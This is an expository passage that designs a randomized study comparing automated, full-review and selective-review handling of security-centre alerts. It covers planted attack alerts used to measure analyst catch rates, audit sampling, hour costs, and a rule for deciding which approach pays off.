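A security centre with 650 alerts a day receives about 117,000 in six months. The study groups related alerts into incidents and randomly assigns the incidents to three arms of about 39,000 alerts each. In the automation arm, the software's verdicts take effect at once. In the full-review arm, an analyst checks every verdict before it takes effect. In the selective arm, analysts check the alerts the software escalates and its lowest-confidence dismissals, together about a quarter of the alerts.

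Real attacks are too rare for the team to measure the catch rate from them alone. If one alert in 1,000 comes from an attack, each arm will contain only about 39 such alerts. The team therefore replays recorded attacks through the software, keeps the alerts it wrongly dismisses and plants 390 of them in each of the two arms with analysts. That would be enough to estimate a catch rate to within about five percentage points. The team plants one for every 200 alerts in half of the weeks and three for every 200 in the others, to test whether detection depends on how common attacks are. In the selective arm, a planted attack that the software confidently dismissed never reaches an analyst and counts as missed.

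Producing 780 convincing attack alerts may be the hardest part. Twenty versions of the same attack are a much weaker test than twenty different attacks, so the team should report how many distinct attack methods it used.

For natural alerts, two senior analysts investigate a random sample of 600 from each arm without seeing the earlier decisions. They sample escalated, dismissed and overturned alerts at different rates and weight the results accordingly. The team then waits 90 days for evidence of intrusions it missed, which brings the study to nine months. It also compares how many attacks each arm confirmed and records response times.

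At five minutes an alert, the two arms with analysts would take about 4,100 hours, though the centre would normally spend many of those hours on triage anyway. The audit would take another 1,800 hours if each senior analyst spent half an hour on each alert. To limit the danger, the senior analysts should examine their sample from the automation arm within a day, and the centre should stop that arm if they find more missed attacks than it agreed to tolerate. The centre could also reduce the risk by keeping its most important servers out of that arm, but it would then have to keep them out of the other arms too, and the results wouldn't apply to them.

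| Result | View it favours |
|---|---|
| Full review has the lowest total cost, counting missed attacks, needless investigations and review time | Analysts catch what software misses |
| Automation has the lowest total cost | Weaker reviewers make results worse |
| Selective review has the lowest total cost | Review belongs where people are likely to help |
| Analysts catch few planted errors in either arm | None, but it weakens any claim that their review provides accountability |

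Whether full review or automation does better may depend on how much harm is assigned to a missed attack, so the centre has to choose that figure before the study begins. Suppose full review catches 20 more attacks than automation but takes 3,250 hours of checking and adds 5,000 needless half-hour investigations, for a total of 5,750 hours. Full review is then worthwhile only if the average missed attack does more harm than losing about 290 hours of work.
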